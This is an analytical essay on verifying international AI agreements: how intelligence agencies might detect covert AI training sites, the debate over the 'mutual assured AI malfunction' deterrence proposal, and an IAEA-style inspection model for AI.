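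Suppose China were secretly training an advanced model at an undeclared site, and American agencies wanted to find it. Without a treaty that allowed inspections, they would have to rely on spies and on "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, used without the other side's help. A Chinese agency looking for an American site would be in the same position. The arms-control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 relied on these tools and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use such tools to monitor AI computing, so it presumably thinks the present ones fall short.

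### What each source can show

Satellites are good at finding large data centres, because the chips inside produce a lot of heat and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Analysts can estimate a site's power use from the number and size of its fans, although TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. If analysts also guess the type of chip, they can estimate computing power. It is harder to tell from above what a data centre is used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from the research group Epoch AI that even after a perfect analysis of a site "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, the same data centre can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

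Records of chip sales show who could run a large project. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, so there are few suppliers to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it searched only for large sites.

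Electricity use can also help identify a data centre, because its demand is high and steady, like a cryptocurrency mine's, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An agency would normally need a utility's help to see this pattern, but it can see transmission lines in satellite images. Scher and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so it is easier to share with other countries. A determined state could avoid the grid altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100 megawatts would be enough for roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

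Power use can also reveal something about the work inside a datacentre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter could detect training at a site whose operator claimed only to be running finished models. But installing a meter requires access to the site, and a state would be unlikely to grant that for a building it was hiding.

Intercepted communications and hacking are more likely to show what a project is for. Messages between managers might reveal its goals and schedule, and orders to suppliers might reveal its size. An intelligence agency that hacked into the right network could even copy the model and test it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither data centres nor AI companies secure enough to stop a state from stealing models. But that report was about ordinary facilities,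 and a secret project would probably have stricter security and might not be connected to outside networks.

Human sources can explain both the building and the work done in it, but each person may know only a small part. An electrician knows how much power the building needs, and an engineer knows what the model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that companies named in papers on their models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders and suppliers. Any of these people might reveal what they know, but a government could choose a smaller team, vet its members and watch them. AI that writes software could make the team smaller still.

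### How large a project could stay hidden

The clearest published estimates come from Koopmanschap and Barten. They measure a site in H100-chip equivalents and assume at first that nobody is trying to hide it.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What a satellite would see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | Mostly detectable |
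| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The 10-megawatt limit is based on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier for recognising data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also covers only AI chips, not large numbers of ordinary gaming chips.

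They think nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for worldwide, since many of the 4.5 million that Epoch had not traced to a company probably have ordinary owners. No hidden site could hold more than that unless the production figures are incomplete.

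How reassuring these limits are depends on the size of the project the agencies need to find. Epoch AI's 2025 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A project that large would be very hard to hide. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, and V3 was less than a year behind the best American models.

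The limit in the agreement matters just as much. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would pass 10²⁵ in about a month but would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. The agencies would therefore have years to notice the site if the limit were 10²⁷, but at 10²⁵ it could break the agreement before anyone had finished studying the pictures.

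Hiding a site from one intelligence source can expose it to another. A government might build underground or under the sea to avoid satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would then need specialised contractors, who could reveal the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site is easiest to notice while ships are laying its power cables.

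The case for layered verification is that no single method is foolproof, but several together could cover each other's gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) made this argument, and Baker and colleagues developed it into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement because a state can evade them. The technical layers still need a lot of research. Intelligence agencies already exist and can work without the other side's permission, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness "unclear".

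### What finding nothing tells an agency

If the agencies search and find nothing, how much should that reassure them? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(project | no signal) = P(project) × P(no signal | project) ÷ P(no signal)

The calculation needs three numbers. The prior is how likely a secret project seemed before the search. The detection rate is the chance that a real project would produce a signal, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of a signal when there is no project. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates about China.

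Suppose the prior probability of a secret project is 20 per cent, the detection rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. In 100 such cases, 20 contain a secret project, of which the agencies detect 14 and miss six. Of the 80 without a project, eight produce a false alarm and 72 produce nothing. The agencies therefore find nothing in 78 cases, six of which contain a project. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a secret project from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is reassuring but well above zero.

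The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Belief after no signal | Belief after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 64% |
| 40% | 14% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, a real project is no more likely to produce a signal than an innocent site, so the agencies learn nothing from the search. This could easily happen with a well-hidden site of 1,000 chips. A classifier that labelled every warehouse a data centre would never miss a data centre in a warehouse, so a high detection rate isn't enough to make a search informative.

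Adding a second source helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent sources with the rates in the first row would both miss a real project only 9 per cent of the time, and finding nothing with either would reduce the belief to about 3 per cent. But the two sources may fail for the same reason. A government that put the chips inside a closed military base would hide them from satellites and keep out most of the people who might talk.

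### Why "low confidence" does not mean "unlikely"

An American agency would have to report its conclusion in standard terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets these terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
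| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An 8 per cent chance that a rival has a secret AI project is therefore "very unlikely". Some of the terms cover a wider range than a casual reader might expect. "Unlikely" can mean a 45 per cent chance, which would worry most people in this case.

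A probability term describes how likely an event is, while a confidence level describes how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. Suppose an agency reports that China is likely to have a secret project and adds that it has low confidence in this judgement. It means that the chance is between 55 and 80 per cent but the evidence is thin. Someone who took "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" would wrongly conclude that the agency thinks the project probably doesn't exist. To prevent such confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

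The distinction is less clear in practice. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, criticised confidence levels. The government released it five years later. The paper noted that the original 2007 directive did not define high, moderate or low confidence, and the 2015 version doesn't either. Every agency gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also argued that some combinations made no sense, such as calling an invasion almost certain but expressing low confidence in that judgement. Outsiders can therefore usually learn more from an agency's reasons than from the level itself.

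### The Soviet and Iraqi cases

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, one of the leading outside experts, found this plausible in the 1980s, but he later led the research that traced the outbreak to the laboratory.

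Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The buildings had been visible for years, but they could as easily have been vaccine plants. An agency that found a Chinese data centre would have the same difficulty learning what it was for. The case also weakens the argument that a large staff makes secrecy impossible, because Biopreparat kept most of its secrets for about 15 years with far more staff than worked on any of the AI models in Baker's count.

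The American estimate of October 2002 was wrong in the opposite direction. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Some of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories. Official inquiries found that analysts had often taken a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons programmes.

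Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of a secret project is a mistake in Bayesian terms too. If the project would leave no trace, finding nothing doesn't disprove it, but doesn't make it more likely either. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* comes close to this error. It argues that a huge military complex in Beijing would be a good place to hide an AI data centre because it has tight security and signs of underground construction. But a military headquarters would have these with or without a data centre, so they are hardly evidence of one.

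The US government had relevant expertise when its intelligence agencies wrote their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Energy Department's specialists doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the estimate's judgement on the nuclear programme. The estimate also gave confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University paper. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether agencies expressed uncertainty properly, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203.

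### What former officials told Schneider

Intelligence agencies' advantage over outside researchers in understanding China may be smaller than outsiders assume. Former intelligence officials told Schneider that classified work substantially improves analysis of the next one to three months, but that the advantage from spies and intercepts starts to fade quickly after three to six months. One former CIA analyst told him the worst problem was that too many people working on China were not China experts, because demand for analysis had grown faster than the agencies could hire and train specialists. Several former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts said they could do deep research only after they left.

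This testimony has weaknesses. Schneider doesn't name these people or say how many made the claim about months, and the complaint about non-specialists comes from one person. People who have left an agency may be more critical than those who stayed, and Schneider was arguing for more funding for research outside government. The conversations took place in 2022 or earlier, so the staffing may have changed since.

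Other evidence supports this. Schneider cites a 2021 Bloomberg report that senior officials were frustrated by a lack of good intelligence on Xi Jinping's inner circle. He also cites a 2014 study based on interviews with more than 200 American foreign-policy practitioners, who found newspapers as useful as classified information. It is reasonable to believe that secret sources are weak on China's long-term plans, but the exact number of months is less reliable.

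The time limit probably applies less to data centres than to politics. An intercepted remark about next month's meeting soon loses its value, but an agency can check a suspicious building many times, because it doesn't move and the largest sites take up to two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Classified sources could therefore help a great deal in finding a secret project and still be a poor guide to whether Beijing will start one in five years.

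### What outsiders can learn from public material

Outsiders have found secret military sites before. In July 2021, an analyst using open sources revealed a field of missile silos near Hami in western China, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Such analysts combine satellite images with budget documents, treaty disclosures and records released under freedom-of-information laws. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, also works with outside experts and publishes some of the results, according to its *2025 Tearline Yearbook*.

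The same methods work for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on public data-centre lists, which vary in accuracy. In November 2026 Epoch published a report that uses a Huawei data centre at Horinger as evidence about China's shortage of computing power.

Public material is much less useful for judging whether a secret project exists. Outsiders can't intercept messages, and they rarely learn what agencies have looked for and not found. But they can state their assumptions. A researcher who proposes an agreement could estimate the size of the smallest site that would violate it, say whether that estimate allows for concealment, and work out how long such a site would have to run before it could do harm.

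Researchers who read Chinese could also improve the estimates. One widely used count is 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it probably misses many in China. Local planning notices and company announcements could help fill that gap. A better list of ordinary Chinese data centres would reduce false alarms, because analysts could more easily tell which sites had an innocent explanation.

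## Mutual assured AI malfunction and the deterrence scholars' reply

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that states deter each other from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They knew AI and had access to Washington, but none of them was a deterrence scholar. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who all study war and strategy at RAND, replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

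### Why a rival would sabotage an AI project

The argument starts with what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It could design weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a country to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Its promises would not reassure anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not rely on an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful use. The country might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or goes wrong.

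Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If thousands of these systems worked at machine speed, a lead of a few months could quickly become a very large gap.

A rival would interfere rather than wait for this. It could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centres openly with cyberweapons. If that failed, it could bomb them or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this sequence an escalation ladder. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

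*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as the default because powerful states already have the motive and the means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default, and lists precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis asks why nobody has yet seen such threats against AI projects, apart from export controls. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.) The precedents show that states sabotage dangerous programmes, but none involved a target with a nuclear arsenal comparable to the attacker's, as a Chinese attack on American data centres would.

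Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend measures to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond to them. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would not protect them so heavily that only a missile could disable them. Inspections would help each side avoid attacking a data centre that only runs chatbots.

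### Attacking first instead of hitting back

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough well-protected weapons to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first, a condition known as crisis stability.

Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, before the other side's project succeeds. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because both sides could retaliate, not because they constantly threatened to pre-empt each other.

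Hendrycks and Khoja accept the distinction. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They add that MAD's own assumptions have not always held, and that MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who fault MAIM for not copying MAD, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

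Deterrence also depends on restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that an adversary must believe it will suffer if it defects and be left alone if it cooperates. A country that expected sabotage even if it stopped racing would have no reason to stop.

### When a threat of sabotage deters

An example shows what the threat of sabotage has to achieve. Suppose one country, the Leader, is ahead in AI and must decide whether to race for superintelligence, while another, the Rival, must decide whether to sabotage the attempt. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

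| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Leader races, Rival does nothing | +100 | −100 |
| Leader races, Rival's sabotage works | −20 | −30 |
| Leader races, Rival's sabotage fails | +100 | −130 |

The Leader's loss of 20 is the money and hardware it wasted. The Rival's loss of 30 is the retaliation it expects whether or not the sabotage works.

Suppose the Leader thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the Rival will attack and an 80 per cent chance that an attack would work. Its chance of being stopped is then 60 per cent. If the Leader gains 100 by winning and loses 20 if the sabotage works, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 on average, so the Leader races. Holding back is better only if the chance of being stopped exceeds 83 per cent, or in general G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from winning and L is the loss from sabotage.

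| Leader's loss if sabotaged | Chance of being stopped that would deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | None is high enough |
| 20 | More than 83% |
| 100 | More than 50% |
| 300 | More than 25% |

The first row is one of the RAND objections. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and his colleagues wrote that the loss from halting a programme is "essentially the same" as the loss from a MAIM attack, because the country loses the programme either way. If so, a country may as well continue, since it has nothing more to lose. This slightly overstates the case, since a country that halts early keeps its money and its data centres. But Abecassis similarly concludes that the threat of a delay is too weak to deter a state that thinks world dominance is within reach.

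Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats might steer a determined racer away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. If it carried on anyway, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the one claimed in the original paper, that no power would dare to try. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response, but they give no evidence for this beyond the logic of the threat.

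The risk of losing control could make deterrence much easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, with the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as one of the variables. In the example above, suppose the Leader believed that a completed project had a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, at a cost of 200 to itself. The average value of completing it would fall from 100 to 10. Even if sabotage caused a loss of only 20, a chance of being stopped above about 33 per cent would then make racing a losing bet. Persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous might therefore deter them more than a better cyberweapon would.

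### Would the rival carry out the threat?

In the example, a Rival that knows the Leader is about to succeed can expect −100 if it does nothing. If it attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success, it can expect −50, made up of −30 from retaliation and −20 from the chance that the attack fails. It should therefore attack, and the Leader should believe the threat. But if the expected loss from retaliation were 90 instead of 30, the Rival could expect −110 from attacking, which is worse than doing nothing, so the threat would be a bluff.

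Wildeford and Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think retaliation could easily be that costly. Their paper, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that a 2018 American nuclear policy document raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese attack on American data centres might therefore risk nuclear war, and Chinese leaders could decide that American dominance would be less bad. The paper credits the RAND commentary for some of its points.

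Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before it is attacked. This misses the objection, which is about retaliation by the victim. In the same essay, they cite the American threat to answer devastating cyberattacks with nuclear weapons as an example of a vague warning that works. If that threat works, it should also discourage China from attacking American data centres.

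Harsher sabotage does not solve this. The table above shows that a larger loss for the Leader makes deterrence easier, but an attack that caused one would also provoke stronger retaliation. Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which makes a country regret the action even if it succeeds. Abecassis notes that theorists often consider denial more stable, but he thinks MAIM would probably fall short on denial and have to rely on punishment.

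How well denial would work depends on the number of targets. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They also point to weak security at AI companies and fragile chip supply chains. They may be right that an attacker could start with a few sites, because the computing power behind the most advanced AI is currently very centralised. But to stop a project for good, the attacker would also have to deal with other data centres that could take over the work. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training across many places.

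Cyberattacks would avoid some of the dangers of missiles but might achieve less. Abecassis notes that a developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. He admits the sample is small, and players in a game may behave differently from governments.

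The balance could also change as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to MAIM, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that covert sabotage may become infeasible. The threat would then rest entirely on missiles, a situation they call dangerously unstable. The recommendation to leave AI projects vulnerable is meant to prevent this, but it would also make it easier for spies and criminals to steal models from poorly protected companies.

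### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because a country can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers. The first is that they did name a red line, intelligence recursion. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. This is a better red line than "AGI" because it refers to an activity that spies could look for. But AI companies may approach it slowly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A government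 might act too late if it waited until no human researcher was involved, but if it acted earlier it would be attacking ordinary software development.

Their other answer is that a red line need not be precise. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful. This is a good reply to the claim that deterrence always needs an exact threshold, but both sides can see where the aircraft is. With a secret AI project, the rival may know neither where the line is nor how close the other country has come to it.

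### What the rival cannot see

Jason Ross Arnold makes this his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published one of the more detailed criticisms of his own proposal.

Arnold argues that the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack what was only a national cloud-computing project. Or American agencies might miss a new model design and do nothing while China won the race to superintelligence. He thinks both errors are likely because MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centres. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials partly because its developers had improved the algorithms, which satellite images cannot show. Progress might also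 come too fast for agencies to interpret, and in too many laboratories for them to watch. A spy who can tell how advanced a project is can often steal its secrets too, so the target may not tolerate the spying that MAIM requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a description of the world, since a frightened government might attack on bad intelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. It is a weaker defence of MAIM as a policy, because a government that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on an ambiguous report than one that has promised not to.

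They also expect transparency to improve, since the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can already detect the crossing, which is what the inspections are supposed to let it do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence would rely on espionage at first and on verification later. That avoids the circularity only if espionage is good enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

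### The temptation to strike early

Suppose the Rival in the two-country example no longer knows whether the Leader is close to success, and puts the chance at *b*. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −100*b*. Attacking now brings retaliation worth −30 whether or not the Leader is close, and fails one time in five if the Leader is close, so its expected value is −30 − 20*b*. Attacking is better once *b* exceeds 37.5 per cent, so the Rival could attack even if it thought the Leader was probably not close.

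The threshold falls as the Rival's fear of defeat grows. If defeat counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the Rival would attack at any chance above 3.75 per cent. Higher stakes make the threat more believable, as deterrence requires, but they also make the Rival more willing to attack on weak evidence. Rehman and his colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr quotes.

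Besides attacking now or doing nothing, the Rival could wait a month for better intelligence and attack only if the danger turns out to be real. Suppose it puts the chance of that at 50 per cent, defeat again counts as −100, and a month is long enough to find out.

| Rival's choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Attack now | −40 |
| Wait a month, when sabotage would still work 80% of the time | −25 |
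| Wait a month, when sabotage would work only 20% of the time | −50 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the Rival should wait if sabotage will still be possible next month and attack now if it won't. Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about which of these cases is realistic. Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this taking months to years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. If they are right, the strongest reason for an early strike disappears. They do not name the projections, and nobody has observed a full recursion.

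The example also helps to explain their stabilising measures. With inspections, the Rival would learn sooner whether the danger was real, and if data centres were left unprotected, it could still sabotage them later. Both measures would make waiting more attractive to the Rival. But the Leader has an incentive to resist them, because a project that the Rival can see and stop is less likely to win. The measures would help most if both countries adopted them before either thought it was about to succeed.

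The Leader may also be tempted to strike. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack, knows that the other expects the same, and decides to go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a related problem in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the less willing either side is to start it, because both survive if they wait. In the model's AGI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, since a country's rival may cause one anyway. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore does not make either side more cautious about releasing an unsafe system. However, the model rules out any credible threat against the winner, which MAIM is supposed to supply.

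### Alternatives from RAND

Mazarr's follow-up essay proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, the opposite of a MAIM threat. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

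Mueller, another of the RAND critics, has since helped develop a similar idea. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

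These proposals reverse the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to leave data centres exposed so that rivals could sabotage them. Hardening discourages attacks by making sabotage less likely to work. But a rival that feared an American monopoly could see hidden, hardened data centres as preparation for one. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic.

Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields. No country would then face a single moment of defeat that it had to prevent by force. If he is wrong and one country pulls far ahead within months, a promise not to attack would be hard for its rival to keep.

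*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses a more speculative way to make promises believable. A country could install a switch that automatically cuts power to its important military data centres if it strikes first. But it could get around this by secretly training new systems without the switch.

### What a specialist could have caught in draft

RAND's researchers published several of the main objections within weeks, and many of these required no new facts about AI. A deterrence specialist who had read a draft could have pointed out that MAD relies on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption, so the success of one is little evidence that the other would work. The specialist would probably also have asked why a country should halt if halting would hurt it as much as being attacked, and whether the victim's own threats would deter the saboteur. Despite Schmidt's experience of defence policy, the paper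 evidently did not raise these questions, or at least not prominently enough to satisfy the critics.

Wildeford and Delaney also could not tell whether the paper's account of how states would behave was a prediction or a recommendation, an ambiguity that a careful editor might have caught. A commenter defending MAIM below their article conceded that this "could have been clearer in the paper".

Much of the knowledge was also in print. Abecassis built a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence, partly from Mazarr's earlier study *Understanding Deterrence*, and used it to find most of the same weaknesses. The field took up the criticism quickly. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made an audio version of the RAND commentary for its students. In September 2025 Perry World House and RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,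 a collection of papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security.

Deterrence scholars have no special authority on other questions. People who study AI disagree about how fast recursive self-improvement would go, how many data centres the best models will need and how large a gap could open between countries. Mazarr's gradual path and Hendrycks's sudden one are both forecasts about AI. Judging whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power requires knowledge of both AI and deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a rival would keep its ability to retaliate and have much less reason to attack a data centre.

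Delaney has estimated the probability that events would unfold as MAIM describes. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but the result depends heavily on Beijing, since the first two are about what Chinese leaders would believe and do.

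Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, citing "most reports" on official Chinese perceptions, says that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. A government that expected no such moment would have little reason to risk war over an American data centre, even if the logic of MAIM is sound. Finding out what Chinese strategists think would require someone who can read what they write for each other.

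## An atomic energy agency for AI, and what arms-control specialists say

Governments that don't want to rely on threats of sabotage could agree to limit AI and let inspectors check that everyone complies. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that governments are not using them to build weapons. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international AI regulator on the same scale, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a similar agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example.

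Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the proposals generally describe a body that would set AI safety standards, monitor compliance and spread AI's benefits around the world. Some would also have it track advanced chips, as the IAEA tracks uranium.

### How the real agency works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made its job much larger, because almost every country without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept IAEA checks. The five countries that the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, including the United States and later China, could keep theirs.

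Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how the checks work. A government first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators then record how much uranium and plutonium enters, leaves and stays in each part of the facility.

Inspectors visit to check these accounts. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. A government could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors measure many containers roughly and a random sample precisely. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of enough to make one weapon, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics think a country could build a bomb with much less.

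The time between visits is typically one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material.

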